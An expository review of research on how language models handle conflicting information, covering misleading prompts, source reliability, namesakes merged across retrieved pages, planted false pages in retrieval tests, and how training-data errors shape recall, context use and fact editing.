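A model that knows a lot about Curie may be harder to mislead about her birthplace than one that has learned only the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with facts that models appeared to know well. In a pilot study, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights answered 995 questions correctly 30 times out of 30, but its accuracy on them fell to 34 per cent when the prompt contained misleading text. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012.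 The model named Marcelo Viana every time without the misleading text, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading a simulated discussion in which several participants agreed on Palis.

The team measured how well a model knows the facts around a target fact with a score called neighbour-consistency belief:

NCB = p(target) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Each *p* is the share of attempts in which the model answers a question correctly, and *m* is the number of related questions. Suppose a model always gives Curie's birthplace correctly and answers four related questions correctly in 100, 90, 80 and 50 per cent of attempts. Its score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.77. If it answered any one of the four wrong in every attempt, its score would be zero.

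The full dataset contained 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. From the facts that a model had always answered correctly, the team compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores and the 35 per cent with the lowest. Accuracy on both groups was at least 99 per cent before the team added misleading text, and then fell to the following levels:

| Model | Misleading peers: low score | Misleading peers: high score | Misleading sources: low score | Misleading sources: high score |
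|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% | 82% | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 77% | 88% | 78% | 87% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71% | 81% | 80% | 88% |

Some of the misleading text was true. If the right answer was Newton, for instance, the prompt might contain accurate statements about Leibniz. A model that answered "Leibniz" would name the wrong person even though nothing in the prompt was false.

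When all the simulated peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy was 62 per cent for low-scoring facts and 81 per cent for high-scoring ones. Both figures rose markedly when one peer gave the right answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people conform less once someone else dissents. But a dissenting peer also adds the correct name to the prompt, and unanimous peers repeat the wrong one, so part of the effect could be the response to repetition that Schuster's team found.

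The comparison does not prove that related knowledge protects the target fact, because a model that knows many facts about an entity has probably also read the target fact more often. Evidence from other languages fits the same pattern but does not settle the cause. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicting sources in multilingual models, found the highest accuracy where a model's memory was correct in both languages and the lowest where it was reliable in neither.

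Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 32B on 100 facts it had not known, teaching it to give the same answer whatever related or irrelevant text came before the question. It then answered 61 per cent correctly under misleading pressure, compared with 33 per cent after the better of two standard training methods. The same training would also make a newly learned falsehood harder to correct through the prompt.

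### Reporting the disagreement

A model can tell the user that its sources disagree instead of choosing between Warsaw and Lisbon. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models do this. A language model breaks an answer into claims and checks each one against every document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so an answer with four such claims out of six scores 0.67. Another score averages the proportion of relevant documents that contradict each claim, to distinguish an even split from a single contradicting document. Lower scores are better on both measures.

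Acknowledging the conflict can raise an answer's score, because a document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim. The Lisbon page conflicts with "Curie was born in Warsaw", but both pages partly support "Most sources give Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, though one gives Lisbon".

The team asked three models to write 100 short reports each from documents that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.51, GPT-5.4 Nano 0.53 and Qwen3 32B 0.54. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts changed these scores only to 0.50, 0.51 and 0.56. The method may count two conflicting claims when a report correctly attributes opposite positions to different sources, so the models may have followed the instructions better than the scores suggest.

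Detecting conflicts was more clearly useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the team told models which of their claims were in conflict and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 85 to 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when the prompt only encouraged careful use of the evidence. Among questions with a detected conflict, the four models tested corrected 37 to 74 per cent of their wrong answers and made 2 to 4 per cent of their right ones wrong. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it. ConflictScore cannot resolve the disagreements it detects because it treats all documents as equally reliable.

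### Good judgement or a surface cue

Preferring the registry's date for Sarah Kim is reasonable because civil registries record births, strangers on social media usually can't see those records, and the prompt gives no other reason to choose. The same preference would also work well for Curie's birthplace. But preferring official sources can't be right for every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They also note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups may know more about their own situation than officials do.

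Real news outlets provide a better test of judgement because they are the same kind of source but differ widely in reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country and year. They then gave the models another figure, between a third of the true value and three times it, attributed it to one of 132 outlets, and asked again. Models that used reliability well should have changed their answers more for reliable outlets, but how much they changed them barely correlated with the outlet's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were no better at using reliability, although they were better at keeping answers that were already correct.

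These results are compatible with the strong preferences that Schuster's team found. The names "Civil Registry" and "@GrantedMortal7505" show what kind of source each one is, but a newspaper's name does not show how accurate it is. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate an outlet before answering, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a measure that combined several sets of reliability ratings. Rating the outlet first raised the correlation between its measured reliability and the size of the change to only 0.09. The models therefore had some information about reliability, perhaps from training, but mostly did not use it.

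Recognisable names can also distort a model's ratings. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that models overrated the authority of well-known social media sites, apparently because they recognised the brand. Showing the page's text reduced the error for most models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), by contrast, found that a preference for a source completely overrode the content in some experiments. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that describing a group as experts mattered more than the group's size, and suggests that models have learned to treat the word "expert" as strong evidence in itself.

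On this evidence, models' preference for official sources is mostly a response to surface cues, though it leads to the right answer in many ordinary cases. A model with good judgement would also distinguish reliable newspapers from unreliable ones, and it would not abandon a government registry because a conflicting table appeared twice in the prompt.

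## Shared names and planted falsehoods in retrieved documents

The two pages that disagreed about Marie Curie's birthplace described the same woman, so at most one was right. But if a search for "Michael Jordan" returns one page that gives a birth year of 1963 and another that gives 1956, both can be right, because one describes the basketball player and the other a professor. If a model picks one year, it will discard a true answer, and if it doesn't notice that the pages describe two men, it may combine them into one.

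### From a name to a handful of passages

The search step ranks passages by how well they match the question, and only the top few reach the prompt. The model then has to work out which of them are about the same person.

Matching entities by name works well unless different entities share a name. *HELEA* (2026) studies a related task, finding entries in two databases that refer to the same thing. On a standard test, a program that compared only names ranked the right counterpart first in 82.5 per cent of cases. The researchers then built a test from entries with identical names, such as *Romeo and Juliet* the play, the film and the ballet. The program judged only 41 per cent of these pairs correctly. Because the names in every pair matched, comparing them gave no reason to reject any pair, and the program's score was roughly the share of pairs that were true matches.

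Ranking can also lose valid answers before the model reads anything. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) contains 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. The questions had an average of about three valid answers, each with its own source passage. The five passages retrieved for each question included an average of only 1.2 of these source passages. Other passages could contain the same answers, but GPT-4's responses covered only 41 per cent of the words in the valid answers, compared with 63 per cent when it received the source passages.

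### One biography from several lives

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, retrieved five passages for each name and asked models to write a biography with citations. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a man known for American football. The prompt included the passages' titles, with notes such as "(Swimmer)", so the model had enough information to tell the two men apart.

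Ordinary fact-checking misses this kind of error. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, is the percentage of individual facts in a text that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The Hanley biography scores 100 per cent because each fact is true of one Dick Hanley or the other. Checking citations doesn't help either, since every sentence can cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee therefore proposed a stricter measure. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then finds the real person who fits the group best:

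D-FActScore = facts supported by the page of the best-fitting person / all facts

One example begins with the explorer John Hemming, born in 1935, then attributes to him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It has a FActScore of 100 per cent and a D-FActScore of 71 per cent. When people grouped and checked the claims, D-FActScore was 8 to 16 per cent lower than FActScore for the Llama and Tulu models. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT kept namesakes apart much better.

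Lee and colleagues found similar composites in short answers. They asked Llama 2 7B when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate and gave it two passages, one about Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and one about Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. The model answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The experiments on binding suggest that this can happen because a repeated name matches every clause that contains it.

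The team called a response complete if it gave every valid answer with the right person's full name, and merged if it gave several answers without saying who each one was about. Other responses covered only some of the people, gave one answer without saying who it was about, or gave no answer. The table shows the results with the source passages in the prompt, before and after the team added two worked examples.

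| Model | Complete | Merged | Complete, with examples | Merged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 21% | 59% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 19% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 23% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 20% | 10% | 19% |

About one in five answers from each model was merged, and the examples clearly reduced that share only for GPT-4. All five models did far better when the prompt contained a single passage, so they could read the passages but often failed to keep them apart.

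### WhoQA

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) introduced another early test of shared names, WhoQA, in *Who's Who*. They grouped Wikipedia entities by name and asked about a property that every entity in the group had, such as occupation or date of birth. For example, the question "What is George Washington's occupation?" comes with passages about the president, a Belgian-born inventor and a jazz trombonist. After two annotators checked the passages, 5,152 questions remained, covering 13 properties. Each question has two to eight different answers, with an average of 3.25.

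A response counts as correct only if it contains every answer that the passages support. The team tested 11 models in three conditions: with one passage at a time, with all the passages together, and with all the passages plus a warning about the conflict and some worked examples. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with warning and examples |
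|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 84% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 96% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92% | 13% | 34% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 96% | 10% | 52% |

A small part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a model that must give several answers has more chances to make a mistake. If Qwen1.5 72B had been as accurate on each passage as it was when it read them one at a time, it would have got about 87 per cent of the full questions right (0.96 to the power of 3.25), but it got 28 per cent.

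Models with low scores failed in different ways. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model to questions on which it had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99 per cent of these responses, often with a request to specify which of several people with the same name the user meant. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8 per cent and often gave one person's answer as if there were no others. Declining is unhelpful, but giving only one person's answer can mislead a user who doesn't know that other people share the name.

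WhoQA's rule also has a gap, because it requires a model to give all the answers but not to say which person each one belongs to. A model that described George Washington as a president, military officer, inventor and jazz trombonist would pass, although Lee and colleagues would class that answer as merged. A high score on WhoQA therefore doesn't show that a model keeps people with the same name separate.

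### Knowing a meaning and using it

A question can also identify the right entity by itself. "Provide the founding year for Jaguar" must be about the company, because animals don't have founding years. In *Behavioral Testing*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that stand for both a company and something else, such as Jaguar, Apple and Amazon. After confirming that every model could describe both meanings, they asked about a property that only one meaning has, with and without a hint such as "company Apple". To find out which meaning a model defaulted to, they gave it a list of names such as Jaguar, Puma and Greyhound and asked what the names had in common.

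| Meaning that the question requires | No hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model prefers | 85% | 99% |
| The other one | 75% | 85% |

Sedova and colleagues conclude that models contain knowledge of meanings they fail to apply, and that they are biased towards the preferred meaning. The first conclusion is well supported, because the hint raised accuracy for both meanings without adding facts about the entity. The bias is less certain, because the hint helped slightly more with preferred meanings than with the others, and many of the errors on the others remained even when the question named the right kind of thing. Those errors seem to come from missing facts, such as the founding year of a lesser-known company, rather than from confusion between two meanings.

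No model confirmed all of its own answers when the team repeated them back and asked whether they were correct. Llama 3 70B was the most consistent, confirming about 89 per cent. Asking a model to double-check which Jaguar it meant may therefore introduce new errors.

GPT-4o answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint and Llama 3 70B answered 87 per cent, the best results among the six models. These models, like those in the WhoQA and AmbigDocs experiments, are now old, and their scores reflect the state of the problem in 2024.

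### False pages among the namesakes

A false page makes the problem harder because the model should then keep some of the conflicting answers and reject others. Wang, Prasad and colleagues built a test of this called RAMDocs in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). They took 500 questions from AmbigDocs and collected one to three web passages for each valid answer. They then added up to two passages with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant passages. In their example about Michael Jordan's birth year, 1963 and 1956 are both correct, while another page falsely gives 1998. A response is correct only if it contains every valid answer and none of the false ones.

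The team compared four methods. The two simple ones were answering without documents and putting all the documents in one prompt. A third, Astute RAG, was an existing defence against unreliable documents. The model writes down what it already knows, sorts this and the retrieved documents into groups whose contents agree, and answers from the group it finds most reliable.

Wang and colleagues developed the fourth method, which works like a debate. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a summary that can include several people. The other copies then read the summary and can change their answers, for up to three rounds. If only one page is about the professor, one copy of the model still answers from it, however many pages describe the basketball player.

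The table compares results on RAMDocs with those on two other tests, FaithEval and AmbigDocs. Each FaithEval question has one right answer, but its documents include false answers. Each AmbigDocs question has several right answers, and its documents are accurate.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no documents | 31% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini, all documents in one prompt | 21% | 52% | 25% |
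| GPT-4o mini, Astute RAG | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, debate | 39% | 63% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no documents | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all documents in one prompt | 27% | 54% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, debate | 43% | 58% | 34% |

GPT-4o mini scored lower on FaithEval with the documents than without them, and adding Astute RAG raised its score above the level without documents. On AmbigDocs, however, Astute RAG cut the model's score from 52 to 15 per cent. Astute RAG chooses the most reliable group of documents, which makes sense when only one answer can be true. But when the documents describe several people with the same name, it discards correct pages along with the false ones.

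The debate did best on all three tests, though its lead on RAMDocs was small and it still failed on about two-thirds of the questions in that test. The extra rounds may not be worth running on RAMDocs. With Llama, a single round with the aggregator scored 37.8 per cent, higher than the 34.4 per cent reported for the full method.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of false pages. They took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one page, and added one to three pages promoting the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46 per cent for both Astute RAG and the single prompt. The debate also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than both.

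These figures measure the harm that false pages do once they are in the prompt, not how often a search step would fetch one. The false pages were also fairly crude, since they were real text with one answer swapped, like the passages in Longpre's experiments. The defences might do worse against a page written from the start around a false claim.

### Why counting pages fails

Shared names make it unreliable to trust whatever most pages agree on, which is an obvious defence against a planted page. This is true even if nobody has planted anything, because more famous people have more pages about them. Suppose a search for Michael Jordan's birth year returns three pages that give 1963 for the basketball player, one that gives 1956 for the professor, and two planted pages that give 1998. The most common answer is 1963, which is wrong if the question is about the professor.

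| Rule | Years kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the year with the most pages | 1963 | Loses the professor |
| Keep any year with at least two pages | 1963, 1998 | Loses the professor and accepts the false year |
| Keep every year | 1963, 1956, 1998 | Accepts the false year |

No cut-off gives the right result, because the false year has more support than one of the true ones. Models that receive all the pages in one prompt have a milder version of this problem. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, every page was accurate, but one valid answer was supported by one page and the other by up to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent, because the models increasingly left out the answer with less support. The sensitivity to repeated documents that Schuster's team measured would make this worse.

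Counting makes more sense after the system has sorted the pages by person. It then counts the professor's page separately and compares the two pages that give 1998 only with the three that give the basketball player's true year. The system picks the true year, but only because the planted pages are in the minority. The method also depends on each page making clear which Michael Jordan it describes.

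### Deciding whom a page is about

Recent models can do this sorting well when asked to, if the pages contain enough detail. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested models on people from the Mongol Empire and its neighbours, whose names appear in many languages and spellings. Some share a name, such as the two people recorded as Oghul Qaimish. The models had to say whether two mentions referred to the same person, or that the evidence was insufficient. Chen and Zhang compared their results on 108 pairs when given only the names, only a description of each person drawn from historical sources, or both.

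| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 94% | 88% |

The very low scores for names alone reflect abstention rather than confusion. Sol, for instance, answered that the evidence was insufficient for 95 per cent of the pairs, which is reasonable when given only two names. Qwen3-8B never gave that answer. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. The five models got none of their 25 decisions on these pairs right with names alone. When descriptions were added, they got 24 right and abstained once. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits the rest of the test.

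Qwen3-8B, the only small model, did slightly worse when it was given the names as well as the descriptions. The difference could be due to chance, but in all 13 of its mistakes with the names, it treated two different people as one. It had correctly separated ten of these pairs without the names. In four cases, it mentioned facts in its explanation that could not all be true of one person, yet still concluded that the two were the same. Evidently, a shared name can outweigh good evidence that the people are different when the model is weaker.

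The larger models achieved their near-perfect scores under favourable conditions. Chen and Zhang chose pairs in which both people had well-sourced descriptions, and asked directly whether they were the same person. Someone who asks a chatbot where Michael Jordan studied does not ask it to tell two people apart, and may not know that more than one person has that name.

A system can check whether several people share a name before it gathers material about one of them. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects a named expert's public work and turns it into instructions for an AI agent. The tool first runs one web search and has a model judge whether several notable people share the name. If they do, the user chooses between them, or the tool stops if no user is present. This prevents it from mixing the work of, say, an economist and a basketball coach. However, the check can only catch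 a namesake who turns up in that search or whom the model learned about in training.

A search agent may also misidentify a person early on and base later searches on the mistake. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how search agents fail, describes a case in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to find a person's surname from clues about their education and marriage. One of its first searches returned a snippet from a crossword-solving site about the surname of a South Sudanese person. The model followed this lead with more searches and gave the name of a real man who was not the person in the question.

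## How inconsistent training text affects memory and the use of context

A language model's training text also contains contradictions, some within a single document. These affect more than what the model learns about the contradicted facts, because the model also learns from its training text how far it can rely on earlier sentences to predict later ones. Testing this on a large model would be too expensive, because the model would have to be retrained for every change to the text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, therefore trained small models on text about invented people.

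### Three measures

Each model had eight layers and took four to six hours to train on one graphics processor. The training text described 50,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. The team wrote six versions of every biography, used five for training and kept the sixth for test prompts, so that a model could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence. Another 50,000 invented people never appeared in training.

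The team measured three things throughout training:

- Recall is the share of attributes that the model gives correctly for people in its training text, with no biography in the prompt.
- Context use is the share that it gives correctly for people it has never met, when the prompt contains their biography and those of two other strangers.
- Preference under conflict comes from prompts that give false attributes for people in the training text. The team counted how often the model gave the value it had learned and how often it gave the one in the prompt. The two shares can add up to less than 100 per cent, because some answers match neither.

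### Repetition within a document

In the simplest training text, each document stated a person's attributes only once. The models learned to recall these attributes but could not use a biography in the prompt to answer questions about a person they had not seen in training. When the prompt contradicted what they had learned, they gave the learned value, but this hardly counts as a preference because they were unable to use the value in the prompt.

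The team then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. When such a document first mentions a birth city, the model can predict it only from its weights. At the second mention, the model can copy the city from the earlier paragraph if it finds the one about the right person. Models trained on these documents learned to copy from context before they learned to recall facts from their weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that copying came first because one procedure works for everybody, while recall requires learning each person's facts separately.

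However, when the prompt contradicted what these models had learned, they consistently followed the prompt. They had learned the original values well, giving them an average probability of 99.8 per cent when the prompt contained no biography. But the training documents had never contradicted themselves, so copying a value from earlier in the same document had always worked during training.

### One error in a hundred

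Next, the team replaced some attributes in the earlier paragraph with random alternatives and left the later paragraph unchanged. An error rate of 1 per cent was enough to reverse the preference. The models still followed the prompt early in training but shifted to the learned value as their recall improved.

The model shifts from copying to recall because recall becomes more accurate. If 1 per cent of the earlier values are wrong, copying predicts the later value correctly at most 99 per cent of the time. Once recall is more accurate than that, the model predicts better by ignoring the earlier paragraph. By the end of training, the model gave the learned value an average probability of 99.7 per cent. At higher error rates, recall can overtake copying at a lower accuracy, and the shift came sooner.

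The errors also reduced the use of context, which had fallen to 31.5 per cent by the end of training, even though the models had no memory of these strangers to fall back on. Early in training, the models attended mostly to the answer in the biography. Later they attended more to the name in the question, even when the name was new to them. Kim and colleagues think the copying mechanism deteriorated because the models used it less. The change in attention fits this explanation but does not prove it.

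### Why common and rare people differ

Every person in these documents appeared equally often, whereas real text mentions a few people constantly and most people rarely. To imitate this, the team ranked the 50,000 people and chose the person of rank *r* with probability

P(r) = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000)

By this formula, the most common 5 per cent of people receive about 74 per cent of the mentions, and the rarest 5 per cent receive less than 0.5 per cent. The table shows context use at the end of training.

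| Error rate | Everyone equally common | A few people much more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When a person appears often in the training text, recalling facts about them becomes more reliable than copying from the context. The model doesn't see rarely mentioned people often enough to learn the facts about them well, so copying remains the best way to predict a second mention. These rare cases keep the copying mechanism in use throughout training, and it also works for people who never appeared in the training text.

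When the prompt conflicted with what the models had learned, they came to use the learned value for the most common 5 per cent of people but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5 per cent. They sometimes followed the prompt even for rare people whose attributes they could recall correctly without a biography. This difference may explain why familiar names slightly protected some larger models against false claims.

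Without errors in the training text, unequal frequency did not produce this pattern. For common people, models trained on error-free text gave the learned value in 19.5 per cent of conflicts and the prompt's value in 69.5 per cent. With a 1 per cent error rate, the figures were 97 and 1.75 per cent. When the team doubled the output of the attention heads that contributed most to context use, the model trained with errors still followed the prompt in only 17.5 per cent of cases.

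Kim and colleagues conclude that aggressive cleaning of training text, by removing repetition and evening out how often topics appear, could make a model worse at combining its two sources of knowledge. Their experiments support this for repetition within a document, but they did not test removing duplicate documents.

### Checks on larger models

Kim and colleagues used countries' capitals to test published snapshots of Pythia and Olmo from different stages of training. They measured context use with 100 invented countries. As in the small models, context use appeared before recall, and the models at first followed false capitals in the prompt but later gave the true ones more often. By the end of training, the larger Pythia models favoured the learned capital more strongly than the smaller ones did.

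These results show that the sequence also occurs in models trained on real text, but nobody varied the text, so it is unclear whether repetition, errors and unequal frequency caused it.

Later training can undo the preference. The team compared the finished models with versions that had received further training on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and answers:

| Model | Learned capital, before → after | False capital, before → after |
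|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 87% → 18% | 5% → 78% |
| Olmo 7B | 55% → 21% | 39% → 72% |

Further training changed the small models just as easily. After 500 more steps on text about 1,000 people, a model trained on error-free text relied more on the prompt, while one trained on text with errors relied more on its memory, especially for facts it had learned well. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3 models finetuned with up to eight relevant documents beside each question. Models finetuned with more documents later did better when the prompt supported the right answer, but worse when it supported a wrong one or contained no documents.

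Instruction finetuning does not always push models towards the prompt, however. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and finetuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The share of answers that followed a false claim depended on how the prompt presented it:

| Model | One false sentence, base → finetuned | Coherent false passage, base → finetuned |
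|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 26% | 98% → 95% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% → 22% | 100% → 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% → 37% | 100% → 99% |

Finetuning made these models much more resistant to a bare false sentence, but it made Pythia and Olmo less resistant. The two groups of models had different finetuning data and were asked different questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The finetuning data is a plausible cause because, in Kim's experiments on small models, changing the error rate alone shifted the preference in either direction. Pandere and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads influenced the outcome before and after finetuning, which suggests that finetuning mainly changes how strongly each head contributes.

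### When the training text gives two answers

In Kim's documents, the true value always appeared far more often than any single false one. Two values can also appear equally often in training text. A model that only reproduced those frequencies would then give each answer half the time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favours the truth. The training text contained one correct and one incorrect solution to every mathematical problem. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability divided between it and all the errors that the method could have produced. When one false rule generated all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution received 49 per cent, so the model showed no real preference for it. With one other false rule, the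 model slightly preferred the correct solution, and the reason is unclear.

A model probably has even less protection against false birthplaces than against wrong calculations, because it can learn to calculate a correct solution, but nothing in Curie's name makes Warsaw more predictable than Lisbon. Scattered errors are still less harmful than a consistent one. If half of the training text gives Warsaw as her birthplace and the other half is divided equally among ten wrong cities, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives Warsaw a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong city 5 per cent. If the wrong half always gives Lisbon, the model gives Warsaw and Lisbon 50 per cent each.

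Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined the internals of models that had learned such rival facts. They invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They used nonsense names so that the models would not have seen these universities before. They then trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, further on all the biographies, and trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory ones.

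Each model gave the answer from the second biography for roughly half of the 1,000 people, about what one would expect if neither answer had an advantage.

To find where the answers competed, the team converted each layer's vectors into probabilities for the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies' predictions grew more certain at the same pace until about layer 40. After that, predictions from the copy with one biography per person kept growing more certain, while those from the copy with contradictions became less certain as the rival answers gained probability. In the other three models, the copies also diverged in the final layers. These results show where the answers compete but don't establish where the model stores them. The team intervened only on attention, although feed-forward networks also contribute to recall.

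The team next tried to make the models switch from the second biography's answer to the first. One method replaced the output of a whole attention layer with the output from the copy trained without contradictions. Another was JuICE, which runs a model twice and strengthens selected heads, in this case those that supported only the desired answer. The team repeated both tests with real subjects from DynamicQA, after training the models on passages that contained the original facts and altered versions of them.

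| Model | One layer replaced: invented people | One layer replaced: real subjects | Heads strengthened: invented people | Heads strengthened: real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 43% | 99% | 73% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 27% | 97% | 56% |

An intervention could therefore select either of two facts about an invented person almost at will, so learning the second fact had not erased the first. But the experimenters had to know which answer they wanted before they could choose the heads, which means the method cannot be used to determine which biography is true.

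The intervention also required different heads for different questions. When the team intervened only on heads that mattered for at least half of the questions, the success rate was 5 to 52 per cent for invented people and 3 to 29 per cent for real subjects. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou take this as evidence that models have no general mechanism for resolving contradictions, and that separate mechanisms retrieve the conflicting facts. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find a shared mechanism.

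The models were harder to steer on real subjects, probably because their training data already covered those subjects in many other contexts. Even the conflicts about real subjects were partly artificial, since the team had added the altered passages itself.

### Overwriting an old fact

When a person changes jobs, reports naming the old and new employers can both be true, and a model has to update its answer while retaining the fact that the old one was once correct. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied this with 25,000 invented people whose records covered 2000 to 2024. Each person's birthday stayed the same, while their employer changed about ten times. The researchers trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled.

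The models trained on the records in order could answer questions about the latest facts but largely lost earlier ones. Those trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year, as long as the records and questions included dates. Zhao and Zhu then trained each model on a sentence naming a new employer until the new name became more probable than the old one. The chronological models needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer steps than the shuffled ones. In the largest models, with 682 million weights, the update took a median of 54 steps after chronological training and 87.5 after shuffled training.

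They found that a simple formula predicts the number of steps well:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖)

*D* is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the size of each training step, *A* is a constant fitted to the data, and ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient from the first training example. The chronological models had the advantage mainly because this gradient was larger, not because they were less certain of the old answer.

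As a compromise, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the dated records from before 2021 and kept the later ones in order. The model remembered more about earlier years and still learned new facts quickly. They also changed facts in this model with four editing methods, which alter selected weights directly. The table shows how often an edit changed the model's answers to other questions.

| Method | Facts about other people | The same person's past |
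|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.1% | 81.8% |
| MEMIT | 0.9% | 14.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.2% | 16.0% |
| ENCORE | 0.8% | 14.5% |

Most of the damage was to facts about the person whose record had changed. An edit that correctly updates someone's employer can therefore introduce errors about where that person used to work. A test that checks only the new fact and a sample of unrelated people would miss these errors.

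The old answer can also remain likely after the update. Zhao and Zhu stopped training as soon as the new employer became more probable than the old one, so the old one could still be almost as probable. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights returned to an outdated answer when the question was reworded. On the CounterFact test, this happened in 9.8 per cent of cases after a common form of finetuning and in 1.3 per cent after the paper's own method.

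A model that gives a wrong answer may still retain the original fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty rounds of adding new facts, traces of the original ones remained in the model's probabilities, including those it now answered incorrectly. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a way to recover such facts in OLMo 2 1B by removing a single direction from each change to the weights. When the model had learned 34 per cent of the new facts, it recalled 88 per cent of the old ones with this removal and 73 per cent without it.

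### From small models to large ones

Kim's experiments give good evidence of cause and effect because the team changed one property of the text at a time, but the numbers depend on the set-up. With 100,000 people instead of 50,000, the same model learned to copy but did not develop reliable recall, presumably because it lacked the capacity for so many facts. Recall also did not develop when the team made the frequencies much more unequal, and context use declined when it made them nearly equal. A larger model has more capacity but also far more to learn, so 1 per cent is not a recommended error rate for its training text.

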